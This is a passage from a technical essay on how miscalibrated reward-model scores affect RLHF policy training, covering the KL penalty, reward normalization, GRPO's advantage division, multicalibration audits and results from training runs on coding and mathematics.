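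A β of 1 makes the arithmetic easy to follow but is far above the usual settings. At a β of 0.05, a gap of 2 gives odds of e^40 and the calibrated gap of 1.1 gives e^22, so the favoured response gets practically all the probability either way. With two responses, the scaling factor matters only for near ties. For example, a gap of 0.05 gives the favoured response a probability of 73%, instead of the 63% it would get with calibrated scores.

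The factor still affects how far the policy moves when there are many possible responses. If the scores of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with variance s², the scores of the optimal policy's responses have the same variance and a mean that is higher by s²/β. The KL divergence of the optimal policy from the reference policy is s²/(2β²), so multiplying the scores by 1/0.55 multiplies the divergence by about 3.3.

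These formulas also imply that the policy keeps 2/a − 1/a² of the best possible net benefit, as measured by calibrated scores. This is about a third when the slope a is 0.55 and zero when it is 0.5. Below 0.5, the policy that is optimal under the miscalibrated scores is worse than the untrained one, because the penalty for moving so far outweighs the improvement. This assumes that the nominal β expresses the trade-off the developer wants.

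The same normal approximation gives a reward gain of s · √(2·KL), which matches the square-root relation that Bai and colleagues observed during training. Korbak and colleagues note that their account doesn't yet explain this relation. The approximation explains it for the optima at different values of β, but not for successive stages of a single run.

Actual runs may stop well short of the optimum. With s = 1 and β = 0.05, the formula gives a KL divergence of 200 nats. Huang and colleagues used that β, and even the two runs they describe as overoptimized reached only about 50 and 85 nats. When a run stops early, both β and the number of updates affect the final KL divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly says that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence.

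### Normalizing before the penalty and after it

If every score is c times too large, the standard deviation is too, so dividing the scores by it before subtracting the penalty cancels c. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues did this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models at OpenAI. They rescaled the reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference policy's responses. In some experiments they retrained the reward model 19 times during a single run, and the fixed scale kept the penalty's weight relative to the scores consistent for a given β.

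*Llama 2* (2023) also whitened the reward scores for its chat models, shifting and rescaling them to a standard mean and spread. One stated reason was to "balance properly with the KL penalty term". It used separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, and whitened the scores after choosing which model's score to use for each response. Whitening therefore removes a scaling factor shared by both models' scores, but not one that affects only the safety scores.

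Whitening doesn't calibrate scores. A gap of 1 after whitening is one standard deviation, which could correspond to a 55% preference or a 90% one. A reward model that barely separates good responses from bad ones should have small gaps, but whitening enlarges them to the same spread as a much better model's.

The alternative is to keep whatever spread training produced. Huang and colleagues shifted only the mean of their scores, and used a β of 0.05 for all three model sizes. On validation data, the scores of their reward models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters had standard deviations of about 1.7, 1.4 and 1.9. Relative to that spread, the penalty was 40% stronger for the middle size than for the largest. Accuracy doesn't explain all the differences in spread, because the smallest model was less accurate than the middle one (63% against 67%) but had a wider spread. But part of the spread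 comes from differences between prompts, which don't affect the score gaps between responses to the same prompt.

Normalizing the advantages doesn't remove the factor, because each advantage is already a surplus of score minus a surplus of penalty. In the earlier example, the two responses had advantages of 0.5 and 0.3 with inflated scores, and 0.05 and −0.06 with calibrated ones. Dividing by a standard deviation can't make 0.3 negative. Subtracting the batch mean could, but only if the mean were above 0.3, and a good value network keeps it close to zero.

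The two-response example shows the same thing at the end of training. When the policy reaches 75%, the penalty is log 3 ≈ 1.1 larger for the favoured response than for the other. Calibrated scores also differ by 1.1, so the two advantages are equal and the policy stays where it is. With inflated scores, the advantages still differ by 0.9, and this difference keeps pushing the policy towards 88% however we rescale it.

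Early in training, the penalty is close to zero and the advantages depend almost entirely on the scores, so normalizing the advantages removes most of the factor by which the scores are too large or too small. An overconfident reward model and a calibrated one then give nearly identical first updates, and their effects differ only as the policy moves away from the reference policy. With a very small β, the difference may never become noticeable. *VinePPO* (2024), which trained language models on mathematics, used normalized advantages with a β of 0.0001.

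Even without normalization, the optimizer offsets much of the change in gradient size. Huang and colleagues use AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its gradients, so a constant factor in the gradient mostly cancels. But AdamW, like advantage normalization, doesn't correct a change in the balance between score and penalty.

The names of these steps are easy to confuse. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* lists reward normalization and reward "whitening" as separate steps in OpenAI's 2019 code. Normalization rescales the reward model, while whitening acts on the token rewards during policy training. The token rewards that Huang and colleagues plot already include the penalty, so this kind of whitening doesn't remove the factor either. When a framework's documentation lists "reward normalization", as *OpenRLHF* (2024) does,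 we have to check the code to see whether it comes before the penalty.

Huang and colleagues found that whitening the token rewards made summaries shorter and lowered their win rate, although quality was similar at equal length. Their formula may explain the shorter summaries, though they don't test this. It subtracts the mean reward per token, divides by the standard deviation, and adds the mean back. For a response of 50 tokens with a score of 4.5 and negligible penalties, the mean is 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.63. As well as rescaling the rewards, the formula then adds 0.09 · (1 − 1/0.63) = −0.05 to every token, which penalizes each extra token.

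*ppo norm* (2023), a blog post, argues that reward normalization and reward whitening are unnecessary because changing other parameters has the same effect. This is true if the mean and standard deviation stay fixed. But some pipelines recompute them for every batch, and a policy's responses tend to become more alike during training. If the standard deviation of the scores halves over a run, the same difference in raw scores becomes twice as large after normalization, which has the same effect as gradually halving β.

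### GRPO's division within each prompt

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO common in training reasoning models, has no value network. It samples several responses to a prompt and computes the advantage of each one as

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

with the mean and standard deviation taken over that prompt's responses. A uniform factor cancels within each prompt. It can't return through the penalty, because GRPO adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) contrasts this with PPO, which usually includes the penalty in the reward before computing advantages.

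The division also removes correct information about how much the responses differ in quality. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 give the same advantages. The scores imply that 95% of people would prefer the best response to the worst in the first group, and 51% in the second, but GRPO gives both groups the same weight when it updates the policy. When the policy's responses are almost equally good, GRPO mostly amplifies noise in the scores.

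In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards can make calibration much worse. They trained models to predict the probability of random yes-or-no events. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On synthetic data, the ECE was 0.239 with GRPO, 0.002 with GRPO without the division, and 0.005 with PPO. When a 4-billion-parameter language model predicted the results of gene experiments, the division raised the ECE from 0.036 to 0.292.

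For example, suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and the model sometimes predicts 70% and sometimes 90%. When the event happens, the 90% prediction scores 0.25 higher, and when it doesn't, the 70% prediction scores 1.10 higher. The 70% prediction is better on average, since 0.3 · 1.10 is more than 0.7 · 0.25. After the division, both differences have the same size, so the 90% prediction does better on average because it scores higher in 70% of the groups.

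The same arithmetic applies across prompts with a frozen reward model, even though its rewards aren't random. Suppose a verbal habit raises the score by 0.25 on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 1.10 on the others, so that on average it makes responses worse. If the habit is the main difference between the responses in each group, GRPO still reinforces it, even with a perfectly calibrated reward model.

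Bereket and Leskovec discuss Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Agnihotri and Kapoor chose it so that their calibrated reward "enters the gradient on its own scale". Without the division, an uncalibrated reward also keeps its own scale, so calibration matters more.

### What clipping limits

Clipping limits the incentive to change a token's probability within one batch. With ε = 0.2, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if its advantage is negative. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the advantage, so inflated scores can't make PPO raise a token's probability much further in one batch, though the last gradient step may overshoot the limit.

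The limit applies to each token, not to the whole response. If each of the 50 tokens in a response becomes 20% more likely, the response becomes 1.2^50, or about 9,000, times more likely.

Clipping also doesn't limit the total change across batches, because each batch starts from the latest policy. In the two-response example, suppose each response is a single token. At 20% per batch, the favoured response can go from 50% to 60%, then 72%, and reach the calibrated optimum of 75% in the third batch. It can reach the inflated optimum of 88% one batch later. Huang and colleagues trained for about 2,000 batches, so clipping wouldn't have kept their policies from such an optimum. Only the KL penalty refers to the reference policy, and the scale error changes the strength of that penalty.

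Clipping doesn't seem to add calibration error. Bereket and Leskovec got nearly identical results with and without it, even when ε was 0.001.

### When tuning β absorbs the error

Multiplying every score by the same factor doesn't change which policies PPO could reach by varying β. If a developer chooses β by its results, the factor changes only the value of β they choose.

Ouyang and colleagues tuned β on human ratings of the responses. Values of 0 and 2 gave poor results, and the best were around 0.01 and 0.02. These two differ by a factor of 2, slightly more than the error from a slope of 0.55, so an error of that size may have little effect near the best setting. Other searches are too coarse to show the effect of such an error. For example, *VinePPO*'s search tried four values of β, with gaps between neighbouring values ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 30.

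Aiming for a particular KL divergence also works. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), researchers at OpenAI chose β ad hoc to reach a range of KL divergence they considered reasonable. Ziegler and colleagues automated this in some of their experiments. After each batch, they changed β by at most 2%, raising it if the divergence was above the target and lowering it if the divergence was below. A slope of 0.55 calls for a β 1.8 times as large, which this method can reach in about 30 of the roughly 2,000 batches in their runs on writing style.

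| Pipeline | Scores before the penalty | How the team set β | What happens to a uniform factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Mean 0, variance 1 | Fixed, or adjusted to a KL target | Cancels |
| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | Mean shifted | Mostly 0.02, to reach a KL range | Tuning absorbs it |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Mean shifted | Tuned on human ratings | Tuning absorbs it |
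| Bai and colleagues | Unchanged | 0.001 | Changes the effective β |
| *Llama 2* | Whitened | 0.01 or 0.005, by model size | Cancels if both reward models share it |
| Huang and colleagues | Mean shifted | 0.05 | Changes the effective β |

The table also shows why a β from one paper means little in another pipeline. Copying a β of 0.05 from a project whose reward model had a slope of 1 to a project whose reward model has a slope of 0.5 halves the effective penalty. The same problem arises within a project if a team retrains its reward model and keeps the old β.

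A team must tune β using something other than the reward, because the smallest β it tries will give the highest average score whether or not the reward model is calibrated. Tuning β also doesn't correct the scores, so a policy trained with a well-chosen β can still appear to have improved by 2 points when people's choices would justify only 1.1.

Any other constant in score units needs adjusting along with β. Ziegler and colleagues gave responses that didn't end properly a fixed score of −1, and Huang and colleagues recommend the same rule for summaries without an end marker. Their largest reward model gave two complete summaries by the starting policy scores of −3.4 and −4.0, so an unfinished summary would have scored better than either. Doubling all the scores but leaving the −1 unchanged makes this problem worse. Huang and colleagues also limit how far the value network's prediction can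 move in one update to 0.2. That limit is in score units too, so when the scores are inflated, the value network adapts more slowly relative to them.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how some systems attach the value network to the policy model as a small extra output. The value loss is a squared error, so doubling the scores roughly quadruples it. But normalizing the advantages keeps the policy loss at its usual size, so the value loss influences the shared parameters more than the developer intended.

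With those constants adjusted, a uniform error in the score gaps has the same effect as a mis-set β, but only while the error stays uniform. If the slope falls during training as the policy's responses become less like the reward model's training data, a β that suited the first thousand batches will be too small for the next thousand. If the slope is 0.9 on programming prompts and 0.4 on stories, no single β suits both.

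## Errors that differ between prompts or responses

When the score gaps are wrong by the same factor everywhere, the policy moves too far or not far enough. Errors that vary between prompts or responses can also change what the policy learns. Their effect depends on whether they correlate with something the policy can do more or less of. A calibration check that pools all pairs doesn't measure that correlation.

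### The error in the gradient

Let r*(x, y) be the score that a correct reward model would give to response y, and let e(x, y) = r(x, y) − r*(x, y) be the error of the actual score. Leaving aside clipping and the penalty, PPO follows the gradient of the expected reward, E[r · ∇log π(y|x)]. The average runs over prompts and the policy's responses, and ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make y more probable. The gradient is linear in the reward, so the error in the gradient is

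E[e(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x)].

The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1, so ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's responses to that prompt. The gradient error for a prompt is the average of the reward error times ∇log π. Because ∇log π has a mean of zero, this average equals the covariance between the two. The overall gradient error is the average of these covariances over prompts.

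Sutton, McAllester and colleagues used the same algebra for learned value functions in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2000). They proved that an approximate value function gives the exact gradient if its error is orthogonal to the directions in which the policy can move. They also showed that adding any function of the state alone leaves the expected gradient unchanged. When a reward model scores complete responses, the prompt is the state. If the model scores every answer to a tax question 9 points too high, the error in the expected gradient for that question is 9 · E[∇log π] = 0. The extra 9 points can still make individual updates noisier until the value network learns to predict them.

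An error of scale that differs between prompts gives each prompt its own effective β. If the score gaps for a prompt are c(x) times too large, so is that prompt's contribution to the reward gradient, but its KL penalty stays the same, so its effective β is β/c(x). With calibration slopes of 0.9 on programming and 0.4 on stories, a nominal β of 0.05 acts like 0.045 on programming and 0.02 on stories. If the calibrated scores have the same spread on both, the optimal policy's KL divergence is about five times higher on stories under the normal approximation. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt, as GRPO does, can remove this difference, but normalizing over a whole batch can't.

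For each of 10 prompts, *InfAlign* (2024) compared the reward-model scores of 100 reference-policy responses with their ranks. The reward model was trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. On most prompts the scores deviated from the straight line that the paper calls perfect calibration, by amounts that varied with the prompt. The ranks come from the reward model itself, not from human choices, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences are errors. The responses to some prompts may really be closer in quality than the responses to others.

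An error tied to a trait, such as length or a bulleted list, changes the kind of response the policy writes. Suppose the reward model adds a bonus b to every response with the trait, and one parameter of the policy, the log odds of the trait, sets the share p of responses that have it. The gradient error for that parameter is b · p(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is between 0 and 1, so the bonus keeps pushing the policy towards the trait until the penalty balances it. At the optimum, the odds of the trait are e^(b/β) times what they would be with correct scores.

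Even a small bonus for a trait can have a large effect. If people are evenly split between a response with the trait and one without it, a bonus of 0.1 makes the reward model predict that 52.5% will prefer the one with it. About 1,600 labels on such pairs are needed for that deviation to reach two standard errors. With a β of 0.05, the same bonus multiplies the odds of the trait by e², or 7.4, so a trait that belongs in 20% of responses would appear in 65%.

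Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found an error of this kind. They appended a statement of confidence to two copies of the same response, with a random number from 7 to 10 in one and from 0 to 3 in the other. Reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher number, whether the response had been the chosen or the rejected one in its pair. Language models trained with PPO also expressed higher confidence than the same models before RLHF. The formula predicts this, although comparing released models before and after RLHF can't isolate the cause.

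### How pooling hides these errors

A reward model might give a preference probability of 75% to every pair in two equally large groups, while people agree with it on 65% of the first group and 85% of the second. The pooled agreement is exactly 75%, so this bin adds nothing to the ECE. The model gives every pair a score gap of 1.10, but the correct gaps are 0.62 for the first group and 1.73 for the second.

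If the groups contain different kinds of prompt, their slopes are 0.56 and 1.58. At the optimum, the KL divergence is about 3.2 times what it should be on the first kind and 0.4 times on the second. The average slope looks fine, and no single value of β corrects the KL divergence for both kinds.

Now suppose that both groups come from the same prompts, and that the reward model favours the longer response in the first group and the shorter one in the second. This is the length bias that folding hides. Here it adds about half a point to the longer response's reward, so PPO will make responses longer on every prompt. The policy learns the wrong thing, rather than moving by the wrong amount as in the previous case, but the reliability diagram is identical in both cases.

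Other aggregate measures can hide errors too. In *CHARM*, the average scores that all five reward models gave to language models had a strong positive correlation with human-based Elo ratings, even though the reward models overrated particular language models.

### Does a calibrated reward give an unbiased gradient?

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model for agents that fix software bugs. The reward for an attempt is the estimated probability that the fix is correct. Calibration here means that, for example, 70% of the attempts with a reward of 0.7 are correct, so it concerns single responses, not pairs. The paper includes training experiments, and an appendix offers a theoretical explanation of why calibration should matter in reinforcement learning.

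The argument compares two gradients. Let c be 1 if an attempt is correct and 0 otherwise.

1. The ideal gradient is E[c · ∇log π].
2. The reward model gives E[r · ∇log π].
3. If the reward model is calibrated, E[c | r] = r.
4. The two gradients are therefore equal, and the reward model adds no systematic bias.

The last step doesn't follow. Calibration makes c and r equal on average over all attempts with the same reward, but the gradient multiplies each attempt by its own direction, and attempts with the same reward can have different directions. For a calibrated reward model, the correct statement is

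E[c · ∇log π] − E[r · ∇log π] = E[Cov(c, ∇log π | r)].

The right-hand side is the covariance between correctness and direction among attempts with the same reward. It is zero if, once we know the reward, nothing else the policy can change is correlated with correctness, but calibration doesn't guarantee this.

A constant reward can be perfectly calibrated even though the policy learns nothing from it. If an agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts and every attempt gets a reward of 0.4, the reward is calibrated, but the expected policy gradient is 0.4 · E[∇log π] = 0. This is the limiting case of the result by Razin and colleagues that training slows down as the rewards for a policy's likely responses get closer together.

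A less obvious counterexample also does well on the AUC, a second test that Shum and colleagues recommend. The AUC is the chance that a random correct attempt scores above a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. Suppose an agent solves one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and each attempt's reward is the success rate for its task. The ECE is zero. If the agent attempts both tasks equally often, the AUC is 0.9 · 0.9 + ½ · 0.18 = 0.90, which looks excellent. But the reward is constant within each task, so the gradient is again zero.

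Shum and colleagues pooled 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks before computing AUC and ECE, so differences in difficulty between tasks can raise the AUC. Their third measure is the success rate when the reward model picks one of several attempts at the same task. This measure does detect the useless reward, because equal rewards make the pick random. Computing the AUC separately for each task would also reveal the problem.

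A high ECE is also not evidence of a large bias in the expected gradient. Adding 0.1 to every reward raises a calibrated model's ECE from 0 to 0.1 but leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The appendix gives a formula for the bias due to miscalibration, E[∇log π · (r − E[c | r])], which correctly gives zero here.

### Three responses with a perfectly calibrated reward

A calibrated reward can also push a response's probability in the wrong direction. Suppose a policy writes three responses to a prompt equally often, and the true value of each is its chance of being correct.

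| Response | True value | Reward | True advantage | Advantage under the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The two responses with a reward of 0.6 have true values that average 0.6, and the one with a reward of 0.3 has a true value of 0.3, so the rewards are perfectly calibrated. The rewards and the true values both average 0.5. B's reward is above that average but its true value is below it, so its advantage has the wrong sign.

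In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse policies that assign each response a logit, a number that determines its probability. If the policy can change each logit independently, the gradient for a response is its probability times its advantage. In this example, the correct gradients for A, B and C are +0.100, −0.033 and −0.067, while the calibrated reward gives +0.033, +0.033 and −0.067. The average true value still rises at first, but at 43% of its speed with correct rewards.

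Without a KL penalty, the expected updates favor neither A nor B, and the policy ends up writing each half the time. Its average true value is then 0.6 instead of a possible 0.8. The reward stays calibrated, so repeating the check on the policy's own responses wouldn't reveal the problem. In a real run, chance would make A or B more common, and the reward wouldn't correct the imbalance. If B took over, the average true value would fall to 0.4, and the check would then show overconfidence.

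By contrast, rewards of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3 have an ECE of 0.067 because the reward for B is too low. These rewards give all three responses advantages with the right sign.

The same failure can occur with preference probabilities. Suppose the correct scores are 2 for A and 0 for both B and C, so people prefer A to either of the others 88% of the time and have no preference between B and C. A reward model scores A and B at 0.8 and C at 0. It predicts that people will prefer A to C 69% of the time, and B to C 69% of the time. The actual rates are 88% and 50%, which average 69%. The model predicts 50% for A against B, and because a tie in its scores counts as half an agreement, that pair matches its prediction too. If the three pairs are equally common, the model passes the pairwise check perfectly. But when the policy writes all three responses equally often, the model scores B 0.27 above the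 average, when B should be 0.67 below it.

### Calibration error and the noise in the gradient

Each PPO update uses a sample of responses, so the gradient also has a variance. The sampled gradient can be split into a calibrated part and a part due to calibration error, and its variance is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance. A negative covariance can make this total smaller than the variance of the calibrated part alone. In the *SWE-RM* appendix, Shum and colleagues use the same split but claim that calibration error always increases the variance.

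Two equally likely responses, A and B, are enough to show this. Their true values are 0.9 and 0.1. The policy has one parameter, the log odds of writing A instead of B, so ∇log π is ½ for A and −½ for B.

| Reward for A and B | ECE | Expected gradient | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1, the true values | 0 | 0.20 | 0.063 |
| 0.45 and 0.05, half the true values | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| 0.4 and −0.4, the true values minus 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
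| 0.5 and 0.5, the average true value | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |

Halving the rewards makes them underconfident and cuts the variance to a quarter. It also halves the expected gradient, so the noise is just as large relative to the signal. Subtracting 0.5 gives the largest ECE in the table but removes all the noise without changing the expected gradient. PPO does much the same when it subtracts the value network's prediction. The constant reward in the last row is calibrated and as noisy as the true values, but carries no signal.

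Halving all the score gaps also cuts the variance to a quarter after PPO subtracts a good value estimate. The claim in the appendix is right for some errors, since random errors unrelated to the true values do add noise. ECE can't distinguish these from a uniform shrinkage or an added constant, neither of which adds noise.

### Calibration within groups

The three-response example fails because the calibration check pools A and B, which the policy can distinguish. The gradient is correct if the reward model is calibrated within every group of responses that the policy can distinguish from other responses. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced a condition of this kind, called multicalibration.

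They were concerned about discrimination. A lender could assign every member of a poor community that community's average chance of repaying a loan. The predictions would be perfectly calibrated for the community but would hurt its most creditworthy members. The reward for A in the example is too low for the same reason, since it averages A with a worse response.

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a list, where groups may overlap. For every group and every predicted value v, the average outcome among the group's members with that prediction must be within a tolerance α of v, apart from a small fraction of members. In the example, the reward is not multicalibrated if the list includes {A} and {B}. If α is zero, the errors average to zero in every group. If every component of ∇log π is also a weighted sum of group memberships, the gradient error is zero.

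A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, is enough for this purpose. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) explains that multiaccuracy requires predictions to be unbiased under every reweighting of the data by functions from a chosen class. The average of (c − r) · f must therefore be zero for every f in the class. Taking the components of ∇log π as the functions gives exactly the condition for an unbiased gradient, but it doesn't make the predicted probabilities reliable at each level. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) discusses calibrated multiaccuracy, which adds ordinary calibration over the whole population. This suits a developer who wants both an unbiased gradient and reliable probabilities.

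A large language model can change the probabilities of responses almost one by one, so no reward model can fully meet either condition for it. If every response is its own group, the reward must equal each response's true value, up to a constant for each prompt. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that a small sample of labels can't support a guarantee for every possible group, so they consider only groups that a limited class of computations can identify, such as short combinations of features.

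Their bound on the number of labels that suffice is proportional to log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5), where α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the bound, while halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so a real problem may need far fewer labels. Still, checking many traits roughly is much more realistic than checking a few very precisely.

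*Multiaccuracy* (2018) describes a practical audit in which a second model learns to predict the first model's errors. The audit could work like this for a reward model.

1. Put the two responses of each held-out pair in random order and compute the preference probability for the first.
2. Subtract this probability from the outcome, which is 1 if the person chose the first response and 0 otherwise. The result is the residual.
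3. On half the prompts, train a small model to predict the residual from differences between the responses, such as length, formatting or stated confidence, and from the type of prompt.
4. On the other half, test whether its predictions correlate with the actual residuals.

With 2,000 test pairs, a correlation of about 0.045 would be two standard errors above zero. If a trait favours the first response in half the pairs and the second in the other half, that correlation corresponds to an error of about two percentage points. The audit can find only errors that its features can express.

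Any audit of a trained policy should include the difference between the two responses in log(π/π_ref) as a feature. It measures which response the policy has come to favour, relative to the reference policy. If people choose that response less often than the reward model's score gap predicts, the policy has been moving towards responses that the reward model overrates. This is close to a direct test of the gradient formula, and it doesn't require guessing in advance which trait is responsible for the error.

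### Why the highest scores matter most

PPO uses scores, not probabilities, and near 100% a small error in the probability corresponds to a large error in the score gap. Going from 50% to 54% adds 0.16 to the gap, while going from 95% to 99% adds 1.65, about ten times as much. If the affected bin holds 5% of the pairs, a four-point error there adds only 0.002 to the ECE. The top bins also tend to hold the fewest labels, and in a bin of 100 pairs, 95% and 99% agreement differ by only four disagreements.

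Training then moves the policy towards responses with high scores, including those that score highly by mistake. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a glitch that adds 5 points to its score without making it better. A check on 2,000 pairs would include about four such responses. At the optimum, the glitch would appear in 13% of responses with a β of 1, and in 96% with a β of 0.5.

Shang and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict this. In their model, wrong rewards have a negligible effect if they fall on responses that are improbable under the initial policy. But the initial probability must be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time, so the result covers short runs better than long ones. The early push towards the glitch is weak, because p(1 − p) is 250 times smaller for a trait in one response in 1,000 than for a trait in half of them. Any single long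 response is improbable under a language model, but a trait that many of them share can be common. The benign case is therefore an error confined to a few rare responses that have little in common with the rest.

They also find that giving a bad response the wrong reward is usually harmless if the reward stays below the policy's average. The response's advantage is still negative, so training makes the response less probable. High rewards for bad responses do the most harm. Some errors help. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the others −1. When the mediocre response was much more probable at the start, the policy first concentrated on it and stalled, even though it followed the exact gradient. Lowering the mediocre response's reward to −1, a large error, let the policy go straight to the best response.

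The theory assumes one prompt, exact gradients and a simple policy, so Shang and colleagues tested how useful it is in practice with 13 reward models and four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They changed the usual accuracy measure to ignore ranking mistakes when the wrongly favoured response scored below the policy's average. The new measure usually predicted improvement after training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Weighting each pair of responses by their probability didn't consistently help. The main tests used another reward model in place of human judgement, so the support for the theory is modest.

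Shum and colleagues describe a third way in which a reward model can mislead training, besides calibration error and misranked pairs. They argue that if the attempt with the highest reward is incorrect, it dominates the update. That can be true when the raw reward multiplies the gradient, but PPO uses advantages. If four attempts have rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, their average is 0.65, and the lowest-scoring attempt has the largest advantage in absolute terms, −0.55. An incorrect top attempt still gets the strongest push upwards, so later batches will contain more attempts like it. When labels are scarce, it therefore makes sense to collect extra ones for responses that score well above the policy's average for their prompt.

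## Evidence from training runs

Few studies have trained policies to test whether calibration errors harm them, and little of the evidence comes from PPO with human preferences. Two studies, one on coding and one on mathematics, compared policies trained on better-calibrated and worse-calibrated rewards. In both, the better-calibrated reward also ranked responses better, so neither study isolates the effect of calibration. The clearest result comes from a third study, which used PPO and corrected one specific error in the reward model.

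### Coding agents

Shum and colleagues built their reward model for bug-fixing agents so that training wouldn't rely on unit tests. They compared two early versions, verifier A and verifier B, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked bugs. When each verifier picked the best of 32 attempts per bug, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.7% for A and 4.5% for B.

The policy trained with verifier A as its reward improved steadily, while the run with verifier B became unstable and collapsed. A was about three times better calibrated, but it was also better at telling successful attempts from failed ones, with an AUC 0.095 higher. Both verifiers were trained on 20,000 attempts, but A's data had two successes for every failure and came from several datasets and language models, while B's had one success for every four failures and came from a single dataset.

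Shum and colleagues later trained the same 30-billion-parameter policy with four rewards. SWE-RM is their final reward model, trained on about 100,000 attempts. The "poorly calibrated" model is a third model, separate from verifier B, trained on only 5,000 attempts. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
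|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests plus SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Unit tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The last row shows that a bad reward model can make the results of training much worse, but not that poor calibration was the cause. The poorly calibrated model was trained on a twentieth as much data as SWE-RM, and Shum and colleagues acknowledge that its AUC was also lower. They describe its results as a decrease, but give no scores on these benchmarks for the policy before training, so the policy may only have failed to improve.

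The algorithm also limits how much calibration could have affected these runs. They used group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for a whole response instead of one per token. GSPO normalizes the rewards for each task as GRPO does, so adding 0.2 to every reward, or halving every reward, would change the ECE but none of the advantages. The runs also had no KL penalty.

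The different shares of successes in the training data would cause a more complicated error. If A and B had both learned their own data perfectly, B's odds of success would be an eighth of A's, because A's data had two successes for every failure and B's had one for every four failures. Three attempts that A scored at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would get 0.53, 0.11 and 0.01 from B. After normalization, the advantages would change from 1.2, 0 and −1.2 to 1.4, −0.5 and −0.9. The best attempt would still get the strongest push upwards and the worst the strongest push downwards. This error seems unlikely to make a run collapse, so B's worse ranking is the more plausible cause, though the experiment can't confirm it.

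In the same study, Shum and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in the ratio of successes to failures in their training data. On attempts by one coding model, going from 2:1 to 1:8 raised the ECE from 0.080 to 0.349. The AUC fell only from 0.805 to 0.778, and the success rate when using the reward model to pick the best of 32 attempts fell from 62.0% to 60.2%. Training a policy against each reward model would have come closer to isolating the effect of calibration, but the study reports no such runs.

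### A calibrated judge for mathematics

Agnihotri and Kapoor compared rewards more carefully, changing only the reward between runs, although they work for FuturixAI, which built the judge they were testing. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 5,584 mathematics problems. Each run lasted 100 steps, with eight answers to each of 32 problems per step.

Two of the rewards came from judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model. FuturixAI's judge has an extra output layer, trained for making decisions, that gives the probability that an answer is correct. The ordinary judge instead uses the language model's probability of writing the letter for "correct" next. Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted both judges' probabilities with the same two-parameter formula, fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models. They also ran two controls, one with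 random rewards and one with rewards based on the answer key.

The ECE and AUC in the table come from the 25,600 answers that the policy generated in each run. The last column is accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 separate test problems.

| Reward | ECE during training | AUC during training | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | – | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 0.141 | 0.943 | 75.5% |
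| FuturixAI's judge | 0.074 | 0.956 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | – | 76.9% |

Training with either judge clearly improved the policy. The 1.3-point difference between the two trained policies has a 95% interval from −0.5 to +3.1 points (p = 0.16), and Agnihotri and Kapoor call it unresolved. Halfway through training, the policy trained with the ordinary judge was ahead, 74.8% to 73.9%. Evaluating the same checkpoint twice gave results almost a point apart.

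The interval also accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test problems. Each reward had just one training run, and another run with the same reward might have produced a different result. Even ignoring variation between runs, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.3 points would need about 2,000 problems.

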